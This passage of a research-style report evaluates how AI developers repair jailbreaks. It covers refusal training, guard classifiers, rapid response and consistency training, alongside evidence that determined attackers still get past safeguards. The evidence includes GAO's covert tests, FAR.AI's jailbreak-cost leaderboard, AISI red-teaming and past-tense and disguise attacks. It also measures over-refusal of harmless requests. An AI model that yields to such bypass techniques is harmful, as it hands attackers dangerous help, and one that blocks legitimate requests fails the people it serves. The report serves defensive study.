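The unsafe answers that remained tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This could limit the damage from a jailbreak, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive a vaguer answer. But these tests measured safety and helpfulness on a sample of user prompts, not the success rate of deliberate jailbreaks. The results don't include a false refusal rate either, and the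 nearest substitute is the small rise in helpfulness on benign prompts.

### How people judge different refusals

OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare the answers. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers saw two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's rules.

| | Refusal training (research model) | Safe completions (research model) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
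|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also tended to prefer safe completions when asked which answer better balanced helping with avoiding harm. OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the comparison, but the reviewers weren't shown the models' names or rules, which makes these results more convincing than the automated grades alone.

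These judgments come from people reading someone else's conversation. A reviewer may admire a careful explanation that would annoy a chemist who needed the missing detail. The answers also differed both in how they declined and in how much information they gave, so the comparison can't show whether people would prefer a longer or kinder refusal that gave no more information. Xie and colleagues noticed that their reminder led ChatGPT to add statements about its responsibilities as an AI, and worried that this extra wording would make its answers worse to read without telling users anything.

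## The case that no repair holds against an attacker who adapts

All three repairs lower the success rate of the jailbreaks that researchers test them on. Sceptics can accept those results and still argue that the gains won't last, because an attacker can study the repaired system and keep trying until something works. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

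### Why the attacker has the advantage

Nobody can test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible messages of ten tokens (about eight English words). Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are far too many to test, and current models accept much longer messages. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's July test, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from only 67 techniques, most of them public, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they had the budget to test 1,500.

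A filter or a trained model can generalise from examples to new prompts. But it has to generalise correctly everywhere, because an attacker needs only one place where it fails.

The attacker also moves last. The newspaper has to choose a repair for its crossword chatbot before it knows what readers will try next, while a reader can probe the repaired chatbot and learn from each refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences against jailbreaks. Extra attempts alone can matter a great deal. Coalson and Hong found that random variations of a request sometimes succeeded on models that had resisted nearly all of their standard attacks.

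Attackers can also share the jailbreaks they find. Discovering one may take an expert days, but anyone can paste a finished prompt. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000 and 1,000 people use it, that is $14 per person. So a developer can't assume that a repair only experts can defeat will stop everyone else. But the more widely a jailbreak circulates, the sooner the developer is likely to see it and repair it.

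### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tried to prove mathematically that for any finite set of guardrails, at least one jailbreak prompt will get past them all. He published the proof in 2026 in the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* summarises the claim.

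Vassilev (2025) gives the full argument in an earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He counts filters, safety training and refusal templates as guardrails, so the claim would cover all three repairs. He assumes that the system contains information its operator wants to withhold, that a policy makes some prompts unacceptable, and that every guardrail is a computation. He also argues that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to any of them produces a longer one that is still unacceptable.

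The main step adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Take an unacceptable prompt x and a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits".
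2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now suppose a guardrail could verify a proof of the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which it finds a valid proof.
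4. That program would be short. It has a fixed part, plus about log₂ n bits to record n. If n is a million and the fixed part is 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long.
5. A program of about 10,020 bits would therefore print x, even though every program that prints x is supposed to be longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the guardrail can't verify the statement for any prompt.

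Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Another theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still far larger than anyone could test.

This conclusion goes further than the proof. The guardrail cannot verify a statement about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a filter can decide whether to block the prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, a filter that blocks every message has only one rule and lets no prompt through. To exclude such cases, the argument also needs the premise that the system must answer legitimate requests, and a reason why finite rules can't always separate these from harmful ones.

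Vassilev argues informally that language is ambiguous, so a filter may not have enough context to tell whether a question about how people break the encryption that banks use is about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any useful system, and it is more convincing than the theorem, but it is not a mathematical proof.

### Why existence says nothing about cost

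Suppose Vassilev is right and every useful system has a bypass. An attacker still has to find it. If each attempt costs c dollars and a share q of the attacker's attempts would succeed, then an attacker whose attempts are independent needs 1/q of them on average, and the expected cost is

c / q

At two cents an attempt, beating a filter that misses one attempt in 100 costs $2, and beating one that misses one in ten million costs $200,000. Vassilev's conclusion applies equally to both filters, so a developer can't use it to decide whether replacing the first with the second is worthwhile.

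Vassilev's proof doesn't show how to construct a bypass, and he notes that prompts which worked against an old policy may fail against an updated one. According to Help Net Security, he still recommends that testers search constantly for new jailbreaks, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources". Whether developers are near that point is an empirical question.

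### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

On November 18, 2026, GAO published a report on covert tests it had run that spring. MeriTalk (2026) reports that investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, four widely used US platforms. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to one about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they ran one test per platform and did not tell the developers. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

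The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. GAO's investigators got past them every time and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. They assembled attack plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and consultations with experts. GAO judged the plans largely viable, although IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions some mistakes, such as inaccurate maps. The office withheld its prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

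MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were a snapshot of the spring of 2026, were too few to reach statistical significance, and can't show which platform is safer. If all four platforms had the same true rate of successful bypasses, four successes in four tests would rule out only rates below about 47% at the conventional 5% threshold. But one success shows that a bypass exists, so the small number of tests does little to weaken the sceptics' main claim. According to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepts that someone who tries hard enough can extract harmful material from a chatbot.

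The companies had stronger objections about how much the chatbots had contributed. Anthropic questioned whether they offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. These objections leave open how much an attacker would gain from the bypasses, which is the factor that counts most in the Frontier Model Forum's severity ratings.

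OpenAI also took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. IBTimes UK reports that this generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company has verified the result. The rerun repeated the same requests, so it didn't test an attacker who adapts after a refusal, and the investigators had already shown in the spring that they could get past refusals.

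The tests may also be weak evidence about the strongest filters. Anthropic's published work on Constitutional Classifiers concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and neither of GAO's scenarios clearly involves them. GAO's results show that the ordinary safeguards of early 2026 did not stop a determined tester. But the investigators did not compare a system before and after a repair, so the results do not show how much longer the tests would have taken after another round of repairs.

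### How far repairs have raised the cost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes a similar increase on some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of any single repair, because they may have differed in other ways.

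UK AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The strongest safeguards covered only certain categories of malicious request, and their effectiveness varied between models. A sceptic can point out that every system eventually gave way, though defenders of repairs can reply that seven hours is much longer than ten minutes. How much the difference matters depends on the attacker. An organised group that employs an expert could easily spare seven hours of the expert's time, but someone without the skill might never succeed.

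OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also argues that using several safeguards increases the effort an attack takes. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so the company puts safeguards at several points in the chain. An attacker who gets past one has not necessarily got past the rest. The argument is weaker if one universal jailbreak works at every step, which is why testers put so much effort into finding such jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors to search for them automatically.

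The company says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and retests the system. Quick repairs can raise an attacker's costs even when the next jailbreak is no harder to find. A jailbreak that costs $3,000 to develop costs the attacker about $8 a day if it works for a year, but $1,000 a day if the developer repairs it after three days. Quick repair depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, which is less likely when an attacker keeps it private.

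The system card also gives reason to doubt that training alone produces these gains. OpenAI tested the models without the extra safeguards it uses in production, against attackers that could adapt during a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and other recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still changing the test, but they give no sign that the newest model is harder to jailbreak without those safeguards.

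### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures resistance to jailbreaks by the estimated cost of finding a universal one. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then the more successful ones on 24, and finally only those that passed both rounds on all 72.

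An experienced tester chose the combinations of techniques for the expert-guided attacks, and a program drew the rest at random.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
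| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 about once in every 16 attacks. It found none for the last two models, but a run of 1,000 failures rules out only success rates above about 0.3%. The researchers could therefore calculate only a lower limit on the cost of finding one. The true cost could be much higher, or the attacks they sampled from might not include a universal jailbreak for these models.

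These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. They are most useful for comparing models. The same attacks, under nearly the same conditions, cost more than 50 times as much on the best-defended models as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and this difference is the best evidence in favour of repairs. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, but they did not test those layers separately.

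Expert guidance made attacks much more effective against the weaker models. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random attacks, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order.

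The researchers also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. The better protection in biology evidently did not extend to the other domains, although the comparison can't show which changes to the model were responsible.

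The automated grader probably made all the models look somewhat safer than they were. When people checked 600 answers, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. Timm and colleagues don't think this changes the ranking of the models, and the gap between 448 and zero is large enough to support that view. But a model with no universal jailbreaks in the table could still have some that work on 80% or 90% of requests.

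Sceptics can also point to the leaderboard. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model, so a repair that raises the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 to $14,000 achieves less if Grok 4.5 gives similar help for $58. The repair still keeps the attacker from getting help that only the better-protected model can give.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in two sets of tests

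AISI's testers had much more success against GPT-5.6 Sol than FAR.AI did. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, summarises what OpenAI's system card says about their work. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, for instance to look for software vulnerabilities. They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive security, so an attacker would not have had to accept a less capable model to get past the safeguards.

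The previous model, GPT-5.5, shows the same contrast. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's repair. FAR.AI again found none when it ran its 1,500 attacks against the model.

Both sets of results can be true because the tests differed. Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and sent them as chat messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. They left out methods that search for a weakness by adjusting the attack after each result, because these cost too much to run at scale. They say such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. AISI's experts spent hours developing attacks, and could presumably change course when something failed. They also tested long tasks with tools,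 which FAR.AI did not.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol earlier than FAR.AI did. It tested the model before launch, and Penligent reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI found. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had published the system card, so it probably faced a system with more repairs. This may account for some of the difference in results, but AISI succeeded in every round, so there is little reason to think the last repairs closed every gap.

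Ten hours of an expert's time at an assumed $300 an hour would cost $3,000, less than a quarter of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate excludes the years it takes to become such an expert and the hours spent on failed attacks. Even so, a skilled attacker who adapts may be able to find a universal jailbreak for much less than $14,000 on a model where a random search would cost far more or never succeed.

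## Does a repair stop more than the jailbreak it was built for?

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working will probably try changing it before looking for a new one. So how long a repair lasts depends on how many other prompts it stops besides the one the developer received.

### Three levels of success

At a minimum, a repair should stop the exact prompt that caused the jailbreak. The newspaper can test this by pasting the reader's odd message into its repaired crossword chatbot and checking that the grid doesn't appear. A better repair also stops variants of the technique, such as the same message reworded, translated or used to ask for a different puzzle. The best repair would also stop techniques that nobody had tried on the chatbot before the repair.

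An attack that researchers call "unseen" may use a familiar technique with a new harmful request, a modified version of the technique, or a different kind of technique altogether. A low success rate on unseen attacks means little unless the reader knows what was new about them.

What the attacker knows also matters. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule. It does not claim that the defence is robust against attackers who know the rule.

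### Turning a few jailbreaks into thousands

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues reported the first direct experiment on how far a repaired filter generalises. They assumed that developers can't prevent every jailbreak but can detect some successful ones afterwards and repair the system quickly. They wanted to know how much protection a developer could get from seeing only a few examples.

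The study used six kinds of jailbreak: rewriting by another language model, hiding the request inside another task, telling the model to change its rules, very long prompts full of examples, conversations that approach the request gradually, and ciphers. Each kind had one version for the developer to learn from and a modified version, such as a different cipher, for testing. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, in three separate sets of 100 for training, testing the known versions and testing the modified ones.

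A guard model would learn very little from six prompts, so Peng and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write more. They gave it one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. It summarised the strategy behind the jailbreak, then wrote a new prompt that applied the strategy to the new request. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of jailbreak, which produced about 6,000 synthetic examples. They trained the guard model on these and an equal number of harmless prompts.

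Some of the copies were faulty. One was a harmless question about how to build an emergency warning signal from household materials. A guard model trained with such prompts labeled as jailbreaks learns to block legitimate questions.

### Five repairs compared

Peng and colleagues tested five ways to use the synthetic examples. Four are filters, and the fifth adds safety wording to the user's message. The table shows results averaged over three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) after the developer had seen one jailbreak of each kind.

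| Repair | How it uses the synthetic jailbreaks | Known versions | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains a guard model on them and on harmless prompts | Attack success falls more than 240-fold | Falls more than 15-fold, the best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match them | Falls more than 15-fold | Falls, but much less than on known versions |
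| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on these | Falls | Falls, but much less than on known versions |
| Guard model with examples | Shows the guard model the five jailbreaks most like the new prompt | Falls | Falls, with a smaller loss of protection |
| Added safety wording | A language model writes a reminder that neutralises each one | Falls | Falls, sometimes more than on known versions |

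Even the best repair, guard fine-tuning, was much less effective against the modified jailbreaks. It removed 99.6% of successful attacks that used the known versions and 93.6% of those that used the modified ones. If both had originally succeeded 40% of the time, the known versions would now succeed about 0.2% of the time and the modified ones about 2.6%.

Text patterns lost much more of their effect, as expected of a filter that looks for particular wording. If the newspaper's language model writes a pattern that matches "as a pirate, print the grid", the pattern will catch that message every time, but not a request in the voice of a ghost.

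Guard fine-tuning worked much better with more synthetic examples. With one observed jailbreak of each kind and no synthetic examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the known and modified versions. With 1,000 attempts at generating synthetic examples for each kind, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the data in smaller training sets to make them all the same size, so the improvement came from more variety, not just more training.

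The other repairs gained less from extra examples. They roughly halved attack success against text patterns and the embedding classifier. Safety wording did better than guard fine-tuning when there were no synthetic examples, but hardly improved as the researchers added them. Guard fine-tuning also improved when a more capable model wrote the examples. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily as the models became more capable.

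All five repairs increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, with guard fine-tuning increasing them least. But Peng and colleagues had set the guard model's blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged on the training data, which also included WildChat prompts. They point out that the guard may have become better at recognising WildChat prompts in particular. WildChat's compilers had also filtered out inappropriate content, so the test didn't measure how often the repaired guard would block harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those a chemist or security researcher might ask.

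### What the experiment leaves open

The modified jailbreaks in this experiment were all variants of the six kinds the developer had already seen, so the results don't show how the guard would handle a new kind. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so the test didn't include an attacker who adapts to the guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer generates extra examples may be able to exploit the method.

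The automated test of Constitutional Classifiers gives better evidence on new techniques, because more than half of its prompts used techniques kept out of the training data. Even if every successful prompt used one of those techniques, their success rate would still be below 8%. The system checked answers as well as prompts, which probably made unfamiliar techniques easier to stop.

How well rapid repair works also depends on what an attacker can do before the repair is ready. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when misuse takes many exchanges with the model, because the developer then has time to notice and respond. It is much less useful if a single answer can cause serious harm. The researchers suggest monitoring and bounty programmes to help developers notice jailbreaks in time.

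### The repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic expected the filter's wide safety margin to frustrate users.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

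Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company calling it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5, which supported the company's view that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin.

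Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts that use the specific technique in Amazon's report. It says the model may still provide information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure is good evidence that the repair stops the reported jailbreak, although Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much their wording varied. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance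 of getting at least one answer.

Anthropic's post gives no success rate for variants and no false refusal rate, so readers can't tell from the 99% figure whether someone could revive the technique by changing it, or how many legitimate requests the company now blocks to stop it. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. But it doesn't give their results, and their judgment covers the safeguards as a whole.

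The new classifier flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests, which a filter that matched only the exact wording in Amazon's report would hardly affect. The classifier therefore probably responds to something more general, such as requests to find flaws in code, which should help it catch some variants of the jailbreak. It could also be reacting to harmless features of programming requests, which would add false refusals without much extra protection.

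FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it was not designed to find narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's. Anthropic expects people to discover many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones.

The suspension also made this repair unusually safe, because no attacker could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1, while Anthropic worked on the classifier. A developer that keeps its model online has to train, test and release a new filter while the jailbreak still works.

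### Training against requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that many models that refused a harmful request would answer it when it was rephrased in the past tense. They then tried to repair this through counter-training in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. Their experiment shows how easily a model can learn to resist one technique and how quickly the drawbacks can grow.

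The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public collection and used a language model to rewrite half of them in the past tense in several ways. They paired each of the resulting 394 training examples with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that." They then added different amounts of ordinary conversation, so that refusals made up between 2% and 30% of the training data. They tested each trained model on the other 50 harmful requests, with 20 past-tense attempts at each, and on 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

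| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success within 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A 5% share stopped every attack in the test, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Raising the share to 30% brought no further benefit and nearly tripled the false refusals. The 2% version was a reasonable compromise. It did better on both measures than Llama-3-8B, which let through 27% of the attacks and refused 19% of the harmless requests.

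Every version had the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations, from roughly 19,000 in the 2% version to about 900 in the 30% version. The results therefore support adding plenty of ordinary data to a repair, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data could improve the balance further.

This experiment tested new requests with the same technique. It didn't test whether the trained models also resisted rewording in the future tense, which had worked on 25% of requests to the original model. It also didn't measure how often they refused ordinary questions about history. The past-tense requests in the added refusals were all harmful, so a model could have learned to refuse past-tense questions in general.

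Other results from the same study show that protection against one technique may do little against another. Mazeika and colleagues had counter-trained R2D2 on near-gibberish strings, but the model gave a harmful answer to 98% of requests within 20 past-tense attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader. A second grader put the figure at 56%.

Similarly, the newer GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to an older attack but more vulnerable to a new one. Near-gibberish strings that researchers had developed on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense worked for 47% of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o, according to the same grader.

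Putting harmful requests in the past tense also got more of them past filters. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of the requests in the present tense and 27% in the past tense, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion hadn't designed the requests to get past these filters. Some past-tense questions may be less clearly harmful, so the lower blocking rate isn't entirely a failure, but the drop shows how much filtering can depend on wording.

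### Pairing disguised requests with harmless ones

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put harmful and harmless requests in the same seven forms, including fiction, academic research and role-play, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse the disguise itself. They used 250 harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. In the crossword chatbot's training data, for example, one request in a pirate's voice would ask for the whole grid and another would ask for a hint.

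The model learns to begin its reply to a disguised request by restating the request plainly. It then gives the response it originally gave to the plain request, which is a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful answer otherwise. As in other consistency training, no person or stronger model has to write new responses.

Wu and colleagues developed two versions. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training, which uses the disguised harmful requests again but puts the harmless ones in plain form. A-GCRT instead penalises the model for treating the same request differently in different disguises. At each step, it takes three disguised versions of one request and gives each a score s, which is positive if the model leans towards refusing and negative if it leans towards answering. It then minimises

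L = L_SFT + 0.3 × (V + A)

V = ⅓ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

A = max(0, 5 − s̄) for a harmful request, or max(0, 5 + s̄) for a harmless one

L_SFT is the usual training loss on the desired responses, and s̄ is the average of the three scores. V is large when the model's decision depends on the disguise. A is large when the model, on average, favors the wrong decision or doesn't favor the right one strongly enough.

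Suppose three disguised requests for the whole grid score 6, 2 and 1. Their average is 3, so V is about 4.7 and A is 2, and the penalty adds 2.0 to the loss. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model more inclined to refuse the two low-scoring versions. If three disguised requests for a hint score −6, −5 and −4, then A is zero and V is only 0.67, so the penalty is 0.2.

The next table compares these methods with two simpler repairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The disguised harmful requests come from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, where they are rewritten in five ways, such as in slang or a cipher. OR-Bench and XSTest measure false refusals.

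| Repair | Disguised harmful requests refused (Qwen, Llama) | OR-Bench questions refused (Qwen, Llama) | XSTest questions refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1%, 30.5% | 25.7%, 30.9% | 10.7%, 14.4% |
| Self-reminder | 22.7%, 37.1% | 29.4%, 48.4% | 12.4%, 12.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.0%, 53.5% | 78.9%, 75.4% | 14.4%, 11.6% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7%, 46.8% | 56.0%, 64.3% | 20.9%, 16.7% |
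| A-GCRT | 46.7%, 42.2% | 17.4%, 38.9% | 16.3%, 12.9% |

The self-reminder, which puts safety wording around the user's message, barely changed how often Qwen refused disguised requests. WIFA-Boost nearly tripled those refusals, but it also more than doubled refusals of OR-Bench questions. On Llama, ordinary refusal training stopped more disguised requests than either of the new methods, though it also made the model refuse three quarters of the OR-Bench questions.

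After A-GCRT, Qwen refused more disguised harmful requests and fewer OR-Bench questions, but it refused more XSTest questions. On Llama, refusals rose on OR-Bench and fell on XSTest. Wu and colleagues tested A-GCRT on three models with two sources of harmful requests, and false refusals did not fall on both benchmarks in any of the six cases. The result on Qwen also depended on the number 5 in the formula for A. When the researchers changed it to 2.5 or 7.5, refusals of OR-Bench questions rose to 29.3% and 49.4%, above the original rate.

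The measured benefit on disguised requests depends partly on the grader. With Qwen2.5-72B, which graded the main results, A-GCRT raised refusals on Qwen by 24.6 percentage points. With GPT-4o grading the same comparison, the rise was 11.2 points, from 48.2% to 59.4%. The grades differed most for requests in a cipher, where the original model's refusal rate was 10.2% with Qwen2.5-72B and 97.7% with GPT-4o. The fall in refusals of OR-Bench questions was similar with both graders.

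### Does the pairing itself help?

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on several simpler data mixtures, without the additions that define WIFA-Boost and A-GCRT, to find out which part of the method matters.

| Training data | Disguised harmful requests refused | OR-Bench questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With harmless requests in the same disguises | 43.6% | 76.0% |
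| With plain harmless requests and restating | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With disguised harmless requests and restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Disguising harmless requests in the same way did not reduce false refusals in this test, whether or not the model also learned to restate the request. Combining the two methods mainly helped the model refuse harmful requests. Most of the reduction in false refusals came later, from A-GCRT's two penalties together. With only the V penalty, Qwen still refused 74.5% of OR-Bench questions, and with only the A penalty it refused 48.7%.

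These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that harmless lookalikes reduced false refusals. The tests may partly explain the difference. OR-Bench and XSTest questions sound dangerous but are plainly worded, so they don't test whether a model has stopped treating fiction or role-play as a sign of harm. Gupta and colleagues tested harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, which is closer to the problem the pairing is meant to solve.

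### From known disguises to other attacks

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of attack outside the seven forms used in training. The average success rate across Qwen, Llama and a Mistral model fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. However, five of the 15 were well-known role-play prompts, and the training data had included role-play. Without those five, the average still fell from 39.5% to 9.5% with WIFA-Boost and to 11.9% with A-GCRT, so the protection extended beyond the attacks that most obviously resembled the training examples.

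The 15 included past-tense requests, which the models had not been trained on. On Qwen, the success rate of these requests fell from 29.0% to 4.5% with WIFA-Boost and 11.5% with A-GCRT. On Mistral, it fell only from 32.0% to 17.0% with WIFA-Boost and 25.5% with A-GCRT. This is encouraging compared with the 2024 experiment, which used past-tense examples as the repair, but the rates are not comparable because the test conditions differed.

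The researchers also ran two automated searches for jailbreaks separately against each trained model. WIFA-Boost cut the average success rate from 47.1% to 8.9% in one search and from 49.6% to 12.7% in the other. A-GCRT cut it to 21.8% and 21.3%, respectively. Unlike a person, neither search could switch to a completely different kind of attack.

The repairs worked less well against some attacks than the averages suggest. One of the role-play prompts still worked 74.0% of the time on Mistral after A-GCRT, down from 89.5%, even though the model had trained on similar prompts. The success rate of cipher attacks rose in some cases, from 10.0% to 17.5% on Qwen and from 1.5% to 9.0% on Llama after WIFA-Boost. A developer who retested only the disguises used in training would have missed this increase.

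## What the repairs cost people with legitimate requests

Repairs that stop more variants of a jailbreak often block more harmless requests too. Developers usually report the percentage of harmless requests blocked, which is tiny for the best filters. But almost all requests are legitimate, so the harmless requests a filter blocks can still far outnumber the harmful ones.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

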